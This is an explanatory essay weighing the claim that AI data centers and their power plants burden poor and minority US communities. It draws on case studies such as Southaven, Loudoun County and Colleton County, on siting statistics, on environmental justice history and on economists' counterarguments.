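# Who bears the costs of AI infrastructure: the claim that harm falls on poor and minority communities

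## What the claim says and what it would take to show it

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power supplies, cooling and network links they need to run. Websites, email and cloud storage have relied on data centers for decades. Generative AI has sharply raised demand for them because training models and answering users' requests both take many specialized chips that use a lot of electricity. US data centers used about 4.7 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 and could use 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030, according to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). AI infrastructure includes data centers and the power plants, power lines, water systems and supply chains that serve them.

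Advocates argue that the pollution, noise, bills and land use from AI infrastructure fall mainly on marginalized groups, meaning people who have less income or political power, or who face discrimination. Most US studies measure marginalization by the share of an area's residents who are low-income, Black, Hispanic or otherwise non-white. Some advocates add that this outcome is inevitable. Other researchers dispute parts of the claim, and published studies disagree, sometimes about the same facilities.

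Advocates most readily cite the case of Memphis. A fleet of gas turbines powers SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of the city across the state line. Qiang and colleagues used satellite measurements to map where nitrogen dioxide (NO2), a harmful gas from burning fuel, rose as the fleet grew in 2026. About 116,000 people live in the hotspot they mapped, two-thirds of them on the Tennessee side. Of the hotspot's residents, 76 percent are Black and 27 percent live below the federal poverty line, compared with 52 and 18 percent in Shelby County, which contains Memphis.

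Loudoun County, Virginia, by contrast, is a wealthy suburb of Washington, D.C., with the highest concentration of data centers in the world. It has 49 million square feet of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative*, and it issued permits for more than 10 million square feet in 2025, according to Cann's *'We've been screwed'* (2026). Median household income is $181,765 and 4.3 percent of residents are poor, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Loudoun County, Virginia*. Data centers supply almost 40 percent of the county's tax revenue, and the county has cut property taxes by about 30 percent over the past decade, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). People there complain too. A retired teacher said at a county open house that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year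 in property tax to stop the construction.

Loudoun is a clear counterexample to the claim by income but a less clear one by race, since non-Hispanic whites make up 48.4 percent of the county and Asian residents a quarter. A researcher who measures marginalization by the non-white share of the population will therefore classify Loudoun differently from one who measures it by poverty.

### What a data center can cost other people

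*The Cloud Next Door* (Ngata, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) sorts the local effects of data centers in Northern Virginia into environmental, social, economic and infrastructural ones. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, gives figures for water and taxes. Some of these effects reach much farther than others.

| Channel | How the cost arises | How far it reaches |
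|---|---|---|
| On-site generators | Gas turbines or diesel backup engines burn fuel beside the servers | A few kilometers for NO2; several states for fine particles (PM2.5) |
| Grid power plants | Utilities run plants harder, or build new ones, to meet the demand | The surroundings of each plant and the places downwind, perhaps far from the data center |
| Water | Cooling systems evaporate fresh water | A watershed, or the customers of one water utility |
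| Noise | Cooling, electrical equipment and generators hum | A street or a housing development |
| Electricity bills | Utilities spread the cost of new lines and plants over their customers | The utility's whole territory |
| Land | Campuses replace open land or sites meant for local amenities | A neighborhood |
| Lost tax revenue | States waive sales tax on servers and other equipment | Everyone who depends on the state's budget |

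A single exhaust stack can harm two different populations. Around Southaven, the rise in NO2 halved within about 3.9 kilometers of the turbines. But the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust also turn into fine particles over hours of travel, and Qiang and colleagues estimate that only half of the resulting deaths occur within about 150 kilometers. NO2 can therefore fall mostly on Black neighborhoods even though most of the estimated deaths happen elsewhere.

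Noise is the most local effect, and the evidence on it is thin. Ngata and colleagues recorded an average of 28.0 decibels in a residential area 200 feet from a data center in Ashburn, Virginia, and 22.3 decibels in a neighborhood two miles away. The test was preliminary and used a phone app, and both readings are low, so it is better evidence that the noise doesn't travel far than that it causes serious harm. They also cite sensor data in which more than 6.8 percent of homes in Loudoun had at least one monthly reading of electrical distortion above the level that can damage appliances, and the distortion was strongest near data centers.

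According to Scott, an average company-owned data center uses 300,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 1,000 households, and a very large one uses up to 5 million. Whether that hurts anyone depends on the watershed. About a fifth of US data centers draw on watersheds under moderate to high stress.

Bills and taxes affect many more people, and they can be unequal in less visible ways. Ngata and colleagues cite a projection that data center growth will add $37 to monthly residential electricity bills in Northern Virginia by 2040. That comes to $444 a year, which is about 0.2 percent of Loudoun's median household income but 1.5 percent of a $30,000 income. The same charge therefore adds far more to the poorer household's energy burden, the share of its income spent on energy. The tax effects differ by place, because the whole state shares the lost sales tax while the county keeps the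 revenue it collects. Virginia gave up nearly $1 billion in sales tax on data centers, according to a 2023 legislative study that Scott cites, while Loudoun County collected an estimated $733 million from them in the 2023 fiscal year.

A group bears a disproportionate burden when it bears more of a harm than a stated comparison group, and the sensible comparison depends on the type of harm. For noise, the comparison is between one street and the rest of the county. For bills, it is between richer and poorer customers of the same utility, and for fine particles, it is among people in several states.

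### Where the argument comes from

The data center debate borrows its terms from environmental justice, the movement and research field concerned with who bears environmental harm and who decides about it. Most histories start in Warren County, North Carolina. In 1978, someone illegally dumped polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which are toxic industrial chemicals, along the state's highways. State officials picked the mostly Black community of Afton for a landfill to hold the contaminated soil, although the site did not meet federal guidelines for hazardous waste landfills, according to The Exchange Project's *Warren County*. Residents began organizing in 1979 and lost in court, according to Georgia State University Library's *Environmental Justice Movement*. In 1982 they turned to protest, but the state still built the landfill. Police arrested more than 500 people over several weeks of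 protests, according to Macmillan's *A Protest That Ushered in a Movement*.

Scholars disagree about whether the environmental justice movement began in Warren County. Communities had fought unwanted land uses separately for decades, and the U.S. Department of Energy credits the Warren County protest with turning scattered local protests into a national one. *Warren County and the Birth of Environmental Justice* reports that Robert Bullard dates the birth of environmental justice to the protest, while Dorceta Taylor holds that people applied the term to the protest only afterwards.

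The case also prompted national research on where hazardous waste sites go. Several early studies identified race as the most important factor in siting, according to BlackPast's *Warren County, North Carolina*. In 1994 President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, which required the federal government to document and address the effects of hazardous waste sites on minority communities. President Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025. The Warren County landfill closed in 2004, after a cleanup.

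Scholars in the field distinguish distributive justice, which concerns who bears the harm and who gets the benefit, from procedural justice, which concerns who decides and who is heard before the decision. Some add recognition, which concerns whose knowledge and testimony count. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, apply all three to data centers. They describe an October 2026 meeting at which the city council of Raleigh, North Carolina, paused approvals of certain large data centers for six months. Residents raised a distributive question, what would protect working-class neighborhoods, and a procedural one, how they would get a real voice.

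Residents can have a valid procedural complaint before a data center causes any distributive harm. In Augusta, Georgia, officials first authorized a $2 billion data center in 2022 without a public hearing. Zakiya Mabery, who lives a ten-minute walk away, found out after the approval, according to ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026). Construction started only in 2026, so the data center's operation has not yet polluted anyone's air. Her objection that nobody asked her would still hold if the data center turned out to be clean and quiet.

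### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that AI's costs fall on marginalized groups may mean that the burden is unequal, that the way developers and officials choose sites causes the inequality, or that the inequality is inevitable. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

To show that the burden is unequal, a researcher must measure harm in both the group in question and a stated comparison group. Direct measurements of pollution around data centers are rare, so most studies use location as a stand-in for harm. The answer also depends on which group a study examines. In the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), researchers at George Washington University and American University found that neighborhoods with more Black, Hispanic and Asian residents have higher odds of containing a data center. emLab, a research group at the University of California,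 Santa Barbara, found that data centers do not systematically go to lower-income, higher-poverty areas. Both findings can be right because one concerns race and the other income.

The blunt version of the causal claim is that developers deliberately target vulnerable communities. The Kapor Foundation, which advocates racial equity in technology, writes that developers are "choosing vulnerable communities as sacrifice zones", a passage that the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* quotes. Showing this would take records of the sites that developers considered and rejected, and of their reasons. In the subtle version, developers need not intend the pattern. Dhanaraj Thakur, a co-author of the redlining report, told Gault (2026), in *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center*, that he doubted developers were seeking out communities of color. He attributed the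 pattern to how closely race is tied to everything else that goes into choosing a site.

The researchers use transmission lines as an example. Developers like to build data centers near them, and past builders often ran them through majority-Black neighborhoods. Two different histories could explain the same map. If the lines went there because residents lacked the power to refuse, the lines are a mediator, a step by which race affects where data centers go, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect being measured. If a city's industrial past drew both the lines and Black workers to the same districts, that past is a confounder, a common cause of the racial pattern and the siting, and leaving it out overstates the effect of race.

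The order of events also matters. In the Augusta development where Mabery bought her house, two-thirds of the people who have moved in since are Black, and some of them must have come after officials first authorized the data center site. A later census would show a Black neighborhood beside a data center, but the neighborhood's makeup at that point could not have guided the original decision.

The inevitability claim is about the future. Paudel, writing for the Greenlining Institute, comes close to making it: "We have seen this before. We know how it ends." Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities* makes a milder forecast, that in regions with a legacy of environmental racism the health effects "will disproportionately affect communities of color". No count of existing sites, however large, can establish inevitability. Someone would have to show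 that the pattern holds across states with different rules and different kinds of facility, and that it persists when governments change those rules. One well-documented reform that removed the disparity would refute the claim.

Proving a weaker claim does not prove the stronger ones. Of 4,283 US data centers, 97.5 percent are in metropolitan or smaller urban areas, according to NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine*. Cities have more non-white residents than the countryside does, so a simple national count of almost anything urban would show a racial gap, even if nobody had intended one. The gap in the redlining report, however, remained after adjustment for population, income, land costs and several other factors. A burden with a known cause may also still be avoidable. Turbines at Southaven without catalytic controls emit more than ten times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity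 as those with them, so the neighbors' exposure depends heavily on what regulators require. Requiring the controls would reduce the burden but might not change who bears the largest share of what remains.

### Tracts, odds and kinds of data center

Most US siting studies compare census tracts, statistical areas of roughly 4,000 people that stand in for neighborhoods. A tract with at least one data center in it is a host tract. Researchers often report the result as an odds ratio: the odds of hosting in one group of tracts divided by the odds in another, where 1 means no difference. The odds are the number of tracts that host divided by the number that do not. With invented numbers:

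- Majority-Black tracts: 84 of 1,000 host, so the odds are 84 ÷ 916 = 0.092.
- White tracts: 40 of 1,000 host, so the odds are 40 ÷ 960 = 0.042, and the odds ratio is 0.092 ÷ 0.042 = 2.2.

The redlining report's odds ratio for majority-Black neighborhoods, compared with white ones in the same state, is also 2.2. It is 2.6 for majority-Hispanic neighborhoods and 4.2 for majority-Asian ones. Gault's headline turns 2.2 into "twice as likely", which treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The difference is small here because few tracts have a data center. The researchers placed 5,291 data centers among some 81,000 tracts, so fewer than 7 percent of tracts can have one. On the same invented baseline as before, an odds ratio of 2.2 means 2.1 times as likely (84 against 40), and 4.2 means 3.7 times as likely. If half of all white tracts had a data center, an odds ratio of 2.2 would mean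 only about 1.4 times as likely.

Host tracts are also a crude guide to exposure. A count of them includes only the tracts that contain a data center, but the Southaven hotspot has about as many people as 29 average tracts.

The facilities also differ. A hyperscale data center is a very large facility built for a single technology company, often on rural or suburban land. Scott sets the threshold at 5,000 servers and 100,000 square feet. A colocation facility is usually smaller, more often urban, and rents space to many customers. Gault reports that hyperscale facilities typically do not go to communities of color, so smaller sites must account for much of the racial gap in the national count. That count weights every building equally, although a hyperscale site rated at 100 megawatts can draw a thousand times the power of the smallest data centers. Generative AI is driving the growth in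 hyperscale building in particular, so an odds ratio for all 5,291 facilities probably describes the internet's older buildings better than the campuses now being built for AI.

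## The case that AI's costs follow existing inequality

The structural argument is that AI's costs follow existing inequalities in land use, infrastructure and political power, whatever developers intend. In its strongest form, the argument is that lenders and city governments segregated American cities, and industry and power lines went into or beside Black neighborhoods. Data center developers want cheap industrial land near a strong electricity supply, so they look in the same districts. Residents there have less money and influence to resist with, and many are already ill, partly from older pollution, so the same dose of new pollution harms them more. Each step is a factual claim that could be wrong on its own, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

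### Old land use and new buildings

Redlining, now illegal, was the practice of denying credit to people in Black and other minority neighborhoods. In *The AI Data Center Boom, Redlining’s Long Shadow*, Paudel argues that it concentrated pollution and poverty in the same places and that the effects persist. Zoning had a similar effect. *The People’s Report* (2026) is a study by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, of data center plans in Prince George's County, Maryland. In the foreword, Vernice Miller Travis, a county resident who helped draft the 17 Principles of Environmental Justice, writes that most environmental injustices began as local decisions about land use.

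Cecilia Marrinan of the Kapor Foundation, writing in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of Bayview-Hunters Point, a mostly Black, Latino and Asian district of San Francisco. The city zones nearly 38 percent of the district for industry, against about 7 percent of San Francisco as a whole, so a developer who wants an industrial lot in the city has few other districts to choose from. The district already has a wastewater plant, rendering plants and idling diesel trucks, and the company Novva has planned a 36-megawatt data center there.

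Federal policy can have a similar effect. President Trump's July 2025 order called for faster data center construction, including on brownfields and Superfund sites, contaminated land awaiting reuse or cleanup. The Center for Health Journalism reports that such sites are almost always in the country's most distressed communities. If so, the order can steer new data centers toward people who already live near contaminated land, even though it doesn't mention race or income.

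A data center's power plants may also go to old industrial areas even when the data center does not. Meta is building its Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, in rural northeastern Louisiana. Three new gas plants will supply it, and the third will be in Cancer Alley, according to Truthout's *Big Tech Data Centers Compound Decades of Environmental Racism in the South*. Cancer Alley is an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi River with more than 200 petrochemical and fossil fuel plants, where many residents are Black or poor. The utility chose a site for that plant that already had a nuclear plant.

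But in both Boxtown and Bayview, Black people seem to have moved toward industry. Boxtown, a mostly Black Memphis neighborhood a few miles from xAI's first data center there, attracted Black people from the countryside because it had so much industry. Companies later abandoned it, and others dumped chemical waste there. Bayview's Black population grew by 665 percent in 1945 alone. Marrinan attributes the growth to redlining, but the district had a wartime shipyard, whose jobs probably account for much of it. Discrimination in lending and housing could still explain why Black residents stayed in polluted neighborhoods after the jobs left, but that is different from industry going where Black people already lived.

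Transmission lines can't be the whole explanation either, because the racial gaps in the redlining report remained after adjustment for distance to major lines. Residents' lack of political power might account for the remaining gaps, which would fit the structural argument, but so might the network hubs and business customers that draw colocation facilities into cities. The gap was widest for majority-Asian neighborhoods, which is hard to explain by power lines built through Black neighborhoods in the past.

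### The path of least resistance

The sociologist Robert Bullard wrote in *Dumping in Dixie* (1990) that polluting industries in the American South had followed the "path of least resistance" to Black communities with too little money and political influence to keep them out. He had earlier found that all five of Houston's city-owned landfills and six of its eight city-owned incinerators were in Black neighborhoods, although only about a quarter of the city's residents were Black.

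In 1984, the Los Angeles consulting firm Cerrell Associates wrote *Political Difficulties Facing Waste-to-Energy Conversion Plant Siting* for California's waste management board, which was looking for places to put garbage incinerators. The firm advised against sites within five miles of middle- and upper-income neighborhoods because, although people of every class resent having such a plant nearby, those residents have better means of fighting it. Its profile of the people least likely to resist included traits such as low income, older age and little education. A builder who used that profile would have ended up in many minority neighborhoods without looking up anyone's race. The report doesn't show that anyone took the advice, and it concerned incinerators, but the reasoning applies to any project that neighbors can delay.

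In a hypothetical example, suppose a site beside a wealthy suburb costs $40 million for land and a grid connection, and the neighbors have a 50 percent chance of causing a delay that costs $60 million. The expected cost is 40 + 0.5 × 60 = $70 million. A site in a poorer district costs $45 million, but the chance of the same delay is 10 percent, so the expected cost is 45 + 0.1 × 60 = $51 million. The developer picks the poorer district even though the land and connection cost more there.

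The argument doesn't depend on developers deliberately targeting minority neighborhoods. Dhanaraj Thakur's redlining report found a racial gap, but he told Gault he doubted that developers were seeking out those neighborhoods on purpose. Gault also describes a case in Taylor, Texas, where a white family gave the city land next to a Black neighborhood for a park. The city never built the park, and the land is now slated for a data center. Nobody need have chosen the site because of who lived nearby. The land was vacant because the city had failed to build a park that a more influential neighborhood might have got.

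On the structural account, even an unprejudiced developer would choose the same sites, so an effective ban on discrimination would not solve the problem. Governments would have to change the zoning, the costs or the residents' bargaining power. Thakur and his co-authors therefore recommend zoning rules specific to data centers, along with racial impact statements.

Some advocates do allege intent. The Lens' *Data centers spark fears of a ‘Digital Cancer Alley’ in Louisiana* quotes a report by MediaJustice, which campaigns on race and technology, saying that tech companies "deliberately build data centers in the South" and are "banking on disempowered cities and towns with large Black populations". This claim is about what companies expect from residents. It falls between racial targeting and the unplanned effect of existing inequality, because a developer can knowingly exploit political weakness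 without caring about race. A siting memo like the Cerrell report would be strong evidence for it. MediaJustice's *Out Now First of Its Kind Comprehensive Regional Analysis of Data Centers* points to the South's history of environmental racism, disinvestment and union busting. That history is a reason to suspect that companies are exploiting political weakness, but it doesn't show that they are.

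Advocates say at least some developers look for places with weak procedures. Paudel writes that the company behind a $10 billion data center in Imperial County, California, chose unincorporated county land to avoid a lengthy environmental review. The county approved the plans despite loud public opposition, and the City of Imperial is suing.

Weak procedures also hurt people outside minority communities. In West Virginia, where more than nine in ten residents are white, people learned of a planned 1,600-megawatt gas plant for a data center complex only because someone noticed a permit notice in the local paper. National Wildlife Federation's *The AI Data Center Boom Is an Environmental Justice Crisis* (2026) describes a discussion at which a local organizer said that even the county commission hadn't heard of the plan. The case fits an argument about political power better than one about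 race alone.

### Old illness and new pollution

Advocates also argue that the same amount of new pollution would do more harm in some communities than in others. They call this cumulative burden, meaning that residents are already heavily exposed to polluted air, polluted water and noise from other sources, and that illness and poverty make people more vulnerable to any added pollution.

Epidemiologists commonly estimate the deaths that extra pollution causes by multiplying the population, its existing death rate and the percentage by which the pollution raises the risk of death. Take two neighborhoods of 10,000 adults, with invented rates, where a new gas plant raises the risk by 1 percent:

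- In the healthier neighborhood, 8 adults in 1,000 die each year, or 80 in all, so the plant adds 0.8 deaths a year.
- In the sicker one, 12 in 1,000 die each year, or 120 in all, so the plant adds 1.2.
- If illness also makes the second group more sensitive, so that their risk rises by 1.5 percent, the plant adds 1.8.

The sicker neighborhood therefore suffers more because more of its residents are already close to death, even if their lungs respond no differently to pollution. Greater sensitivity would widen the gap, but it needs separate evidence. Marrinan notes that low-income Black Americans have the highest death rate from PM2.5. That rate reflects both how much pollution people breathe and how badly it affects them, so it can't show that the same dose does them more harm. Existing pollution supports the argument less well than existing illness does, because it might reduce the harm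 from added pollution. If risk rises more slowly at high concentrations, one more unit of pollution does less additional harm in dirty air than in clean air.

The NAACP applies this argument to Landover, in Prince George's County, where a developer has proposed a hyperscale data center at a former shopping mall site. Landover is 66.8 percent Black and 21.8 percent Hispanic, and 18.3 percent of residents live below the poverty line. Several major highways cross the area, and it has a professional football stadium. The area scores 0.86 out of 1 on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Environmental Justice Index, which combines pollution, social conditions and existing illness.

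An index like this ranks places against each other. A tract can score high mainly because its residents are poor and unwell, so 0.86 is not an estimate of the harm a data center would do. The score is a good reason to look harder before approving a data center there, and the NAACP asks for heightened scrutiny for that reason. Prince George's County is among the most affluent counties in the country where most residents are people of color, so Landover's problems would not show up in a county average.

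Permits can also hide these costs. The National Wildlife Federation points out that a permit may cover only one facility or one pollutant, while residents live with the combined pollution. Ten sources could each stay within their limits and together make the air dangerous if nobody checks the total.

### From climate change to the data center next door

The argument entered AI ethics through concern about climate change. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues criticized the race to build ever larger language models, partly because of the energy used to train them. They drew on the literature on environmental racism, including Bullard's work, to argue that climate change harms the world's most marginalized people first. Their examples were the Maldives and Sudan, whose people would bear part of the environmental harm from large English-language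 models while nobody built comparable models for their own languages.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on where companies build data centers. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from Virginia or Iceland, and the inequality lies in who can cope with the warming and who benefits from the model. Evidence about siting can support or undermine the newer, local argument, because a turbine's nitrogen dioxide harms mainly the people nearby.

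### What advocates say and ask for

By 2025, US advocacy groups were writing mostly about the neighbors of data centers. The Kapor Foundation uses the term "sacrifice zones" for communities that bear pollution for the benefit of people elsewhere. Its *New Report Reveals How California's Growing AI Infrastructure Threatens Environmental and Health* (2025) places 82 percent of California's operating and planned data centers in communities with poor air quality and 79 percent in those with the highest hazardous waste exposure. These percentages are hard to interpret without the matching figures for Californians in general, many of whom also live with poor air. In an earlier analysis for the foundation, Marrinan found that nearly a third of the state's data centers are in the tenth of areas with the most diesel pollution, about three times what an even spread would produce. She cautions that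 this doesn't show that data centers caused the neighbors' poor health.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published a stronger claim on weaker evidence. In *How the Bipartisan Dirty Data Center Boom is Leaving Taxpayers Without Power*, Barrow (2025) writes that placing data centers in marginalized neighborhoods "mirrors the tactics of past environmental racism". But the national study she cites found no overall excess of data centers in tracts with high environmental justice burdens. She also reports a very strong correlation with social vulnerability because nearly half of all data centers are in tracts above the national median for it. About half of all tracts are above the median by definition, so this is roughly what chance would produce. Her regional evidence is better, with clusters of data centers in heavily burdened areas of California, Texas and Illinois, and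 fewer in Virginia.

Many of the groups' demands overlap. The NAACP (2026) wants local leaders to call for moratoriums until residents have full information and officials have oversight in place. It also tells branches to look for clusters of data centers and fossil fuel plants in formerly redlined areas. MediaJustice wants to slow or block new projects and make approvals public, according to Mendoza in *A Review of Recent Reports on Data Centers*. *The Problem of Data Centers*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, adds many proposals on taxes and energy. Greenlining emphasizes bargaining more. It has negotiated community benefits agreements with banks for decades and wants similar contracts with data center developers.

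These groups also disagree about whether a data center can ever be acceptable. An agreement on hiring and investment assumes that the data center will be built. The NAACP offers communities a guide to negotiating such agreements, but one of its principles is that "jobs cannot justify harm".

| Organization | Its wording on whether the outcome is fixed | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Greenlining Institute (Paudel) | "We know how it ends", but also "Without urgent intervention, the current trajectory threatens to deepen the impacts of redlining" | Binding agreements on local hiring, community investment and pollution monitoring |
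| NAACP | Unchecked expansion "threatens to deepen these disparities" | Moratoriums, an end to secret deals, studies of cumulative impact, no building on Superfund sites |
| MediaJustice | Organizers are "halting data center projects" | Blocked or slower projects, public approval processes, protection of natural resources, limits on surveillance |
| Kapor Foundation | Siting patterns "threaten to deepen long-standing inequities" | New industrial zoning rules, health assessments before construction, mandatory reporting |
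| AI Now Institute | The current trajectory "Is Not Inevitable" | Local restrictions, state moratoriums, fewer subsidies, protection for electricity customers |
| Consumer Federation of America (Barrow) | Secrecy makes resistance "almost impossible to win" | Lawsuits, pollution measurements by residents, coalitions |

People use the word "inevitable" about both the construction boom and the unfair distribution of its costs. The AI Now Institute uses it about the boom's size and speed, and adds, "We can choose another direction". The National Wildlife Federation writes that the boom "is often presented as inevitable" and that speakers at its discussions rejected this. Both organizations attribute the claim of inevitability to their opponents. Someone could think that the boom will go ahead regardless but that governments could still spread its costs more fairly, or that the boom is avoidable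 but governments could not make its costs fairer.

The least qualified prediction about who will bear the costs comes from a journalist, in the Center for Health Journalism's article: "the toll will be heaviest in marginalized communities". Paudel's "We know how it ends" sounds just as certain, but the later sentence in the table makes the outcome depend on what governments do. The six organizations treat the unequal pattern as a political choice that is hard to reverse. None of them argues that it would persist under every possible policy, and their demands would make little sense if they believed it would.

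Nonprofit Quarterly's *How the NAACP Is Stopping Dirty Data* argues that "we can disrupt the cycle". It gives the example of xAI, which added controls to some of its turbines in the Memphis area and removed others after the NAACP and its partners gave notice that they intended to sue over them. This is evidence that pressure can reduce a burden. The article also notes that the effects of data centers are no longer confined to traditional sacrifice zones, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that marginalized groups will always be the ones to bear them.

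The inevitability claim is easier to defend if it is made conditional. Developers who try to avoid cost and delay will tend to choose the same kinds of places as long as land prices, zoning and political influence stay as they are.

### Colleton County, South Carolina

Colleton County, on the South Carolina coast, is the case that most closely fits the path of least resistance. In 2025 a majority-white county in Georgia blocked a data center. The developer, Eagle Rock Partners, then proposed a similar one in Colleton, where the Black share of the population is nearly twice as high (Mahoney 2026, *Residents Stopped a Data Center*). About 41 percent of Colleton's residents are Black or Latino, and 23 percent are poor.

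One proposal was for nine data center buildings on 859 acres of timberland in the ACE Basin, one of the largest undeveloped estuaries on the East Coast. The county council had just changed its rules so that a single vote of the zoning appeals board could approve the project, according to *ACE Basin Data Center Draws Ire at Zoning Appeals Meeting* (Nolan, 2025). On December 16, 2025, residents packed a church near the site, many of them having heard about the plan only a week earlier. A pastor whose church stands within sight of the land first heard about it when an activist phoned him, according to *After a white town rejected a data center* (Mahoney).

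Opposition then grew quickly. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) wrote to the board for itself and ten other groups, arguing that the project violated the zoning code and would damage the estuary. The letter's estimate of water use was unsound. The lawyers wrote that a 50-megawatt data center would use more than 530 million gallons a year, not far below the 657 million used by the whole water system of Walterboro, the county seat, but the efficiency figure they cite, 0.32 liters per kilowatt-hour, gives only about 37 million. Hundreds of people protested at the board's meeting on December 18. In January two residents sued the county, arguing that the new rule violated state law, the county's plan and its zoning code, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Landowners sue Colleton County over data center ordinance* (2026).

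They won in October 2026, when the county agreed to a settlement that bars data centers from much of the ACE Basin, as WTMA's *Colleton County settles lawsuit, creating exclusion zone for data centers* (2026) reported. The proposed site is inside the excluded area.

The case shows that a developer can respond to defeat in a whiter county by turning to one with a larger Black population. This is useful evidence because the public rarely learns where else a developer has tried to build. But the case doesn't show why Eagle Rock chose Colleton. The company was working on behalf of Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, and a large tract under one owner is attractive in itself. The county had also loosened its rules, and utilities were planning a big gas plant nearby. Any of these could explain the choice, alone or together with an expectation that residents would resist less.

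Chance and selective reporting could also explain the contrast between the counties. If the Georgia county was whiter than most places where such a campus could go, a randomly chosen second site would probably have had a larger Black share of residents. A project that moved from one white county to another would not have made the same headline. A fair test would track where developers went after every blocked project and compare those places with other sites that had enough land and power.

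The residents' victory counts against the claim that such harm is inevitable. It counts less against the argument that harm follows existing inequality, because the residents had lawyers, a coalition of conservation groups and a famous estuary to defend. A Black neighborhood beside an old rail yard might have an equally good complaint about pollution but far fewer allies.

A few weeks before the settlement, Colleton County's leaders changed zoning rules to allow data centers farther north, according to WTMA's *Colleton County leaders OK zoning changes to allow data centers farther north* (2026). Two utilities, Santee Cooper and Dominion Energy, still plan to build the 2,200-megawatt gas plant there, on the Edisto River. Santee Cooper expects data centers to account for nearly 70 percent of the growth in its electricity demand, so people in the county may live near a power plant built largely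 for data centers somewhere else.

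## The case that the pattern is different, or that distribution is the wrong focus

Few critics of the structural argument deny that a data center can harm its neighbors. Some economists think the total damage depends on how much companies build, so building in different places would change little. Some researchers think weak rural governments or the layout of the power grid explain better than race who gets hurt. Many local officials, including Black mayors, consider the harm small and want the tax revenue.

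### How much companies build

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) makes the case for focusing on the scale of the harm. The same economists produced emLab's finding that data centers do not systematically go to poorer areas. They used a commercial database of 5,105 data center campuses, including those that companies had announced by March 2026. If companies built every campus in it, local air pollution damage from data centers would be about 60 times as high in 2030 as in 2024. They call this an outer bound because many of the projects will fall through.

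They attribute about 97 percent of the projected growth in carbon emissions to growth in electricity use and about 3 percent to changes in where data centers are. For local air pollution, the split is 97.5 to 2.5. They conclude that policies nudging data centers toward other locations "would do little to mitigate their aggregate environmental footprint".

The method divides the country into 13 grid regions, each with an estimate of the damage that one more megawatt-hour of electricity does. Total damage can then grow because data centers use more electricity, or because a larger share of it comes from dirty regions. With invented numbers:

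- At the start, data centers use 100 megawatt-hours, half on a clean grid ($4 of damage per megawatt-hour) and half on a dirty one ($12). The damage is 50 × 4 + 50 × 12 = $800.
- Later they use 1,000 megawatt-hours, 45 percent of it on the clean grid and 55 percent on the dirty one. The damage is 450 × 4 + 550 × 12 = $8,400, an increase of $7,600.
- For the effect of scale, take the 900 extra megawatt-hours at the average damage for the two dates, $8.20. That gives $7,380.
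- For the effect of location, take the rise in damage per megawatt-hour, from $8.00 to $8.40, and multiply it by the average consumption, 550. That gives $220, or about 3 percent of the increase.

The 3 percent measures how far companies' own plans shift toward dirtier regions, not how much a government could gain by steering them to cleaner ones. In the example, putting every data center on the clean grid would cut the later damage from $8,400 to $4,000. The real regions differ even more, from $3.76 of local air pollution damage per megawatt-hour in the cleanest to $17.06 in the dirtiest. Rapid growth also shrinks the location share by arithmetic alone. When electricity use rises sixtyfold, even a shift that doubled the damage per megawatt-hour would account for only about a quarter of the increase. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues are probably right that a mild nudge would achieve little,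 and no single region has room for every data center. But their result doesn't rule out large gains from strict siting rules.

Someone who holds the structural argument could also accept the whole calculation and reply that it estimates total damages, not who bears them. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues write that their pollution estimates "do not indicate which communities receive these damages". Their method treats a data center the same wherever it is in its grid region, and it does not count on-site generators separately. NO2 levels fall off within a few kilometers, so moving the Southaven turbines 20 kilometers would have spared most of the people nearby without changing the economists' figure.

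Scale also affects fairness. Suppose pollution costs residents of one neighborhood $20 each a year and residents of another $10. If the damage grows sixtyfold and the shares stay the same, the costs become $1,200 and $600, and the gap grows from $10 to $600. Advocates who want moratoriums, as the NAACP does, are in effect asking for less construction. The economists' result is a bigger problem for people who would let the boom continue and rely on better siting to make it clean.

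### Rural governments and the power grid

Data centers are increasingly being built in rural areas. The census tracts hosting data centers that opened between 2010 and 2023 were on average 8 percent rural by population, compared with 41 percent for those due to open between 2026 and 2030. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues expect this shift to leave negotiations to the "localities least equipped to secure beneficial terms". They reason that less populated places probably have fewer lawyers and planning staff and less experience with big projects. They didn't measure this, but it is plausible.

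Suppose a county would accept any deal that pays it more than $2 million a year, and the developer would pay up to $20 million before going elsewhere. Both sides would accept any figure in between. A county attorney who has never seen such a deal may settle for $3 million, while a company that has negotiated dozens of them knows how little other counties have accepted. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution told Heatmap that tax deals are often worked out quietly and that the revenue depends a lot on negotiating skill. Secrecy helps the developer because officials bound by a non-disclosure agreement can't easily ask other counties what they got.

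This explanation does not involve race, and the problem also occurs outside Black communities. A West Virginia county commission, for example, hadn't heard about a planned gas plant. In Saline Township, Michigan, a volunteer board faced some of the world's highest-paid corporate attorneys, according to a neighbor who commented on the blog of Andy Masley, an independent writer who defends data centers.

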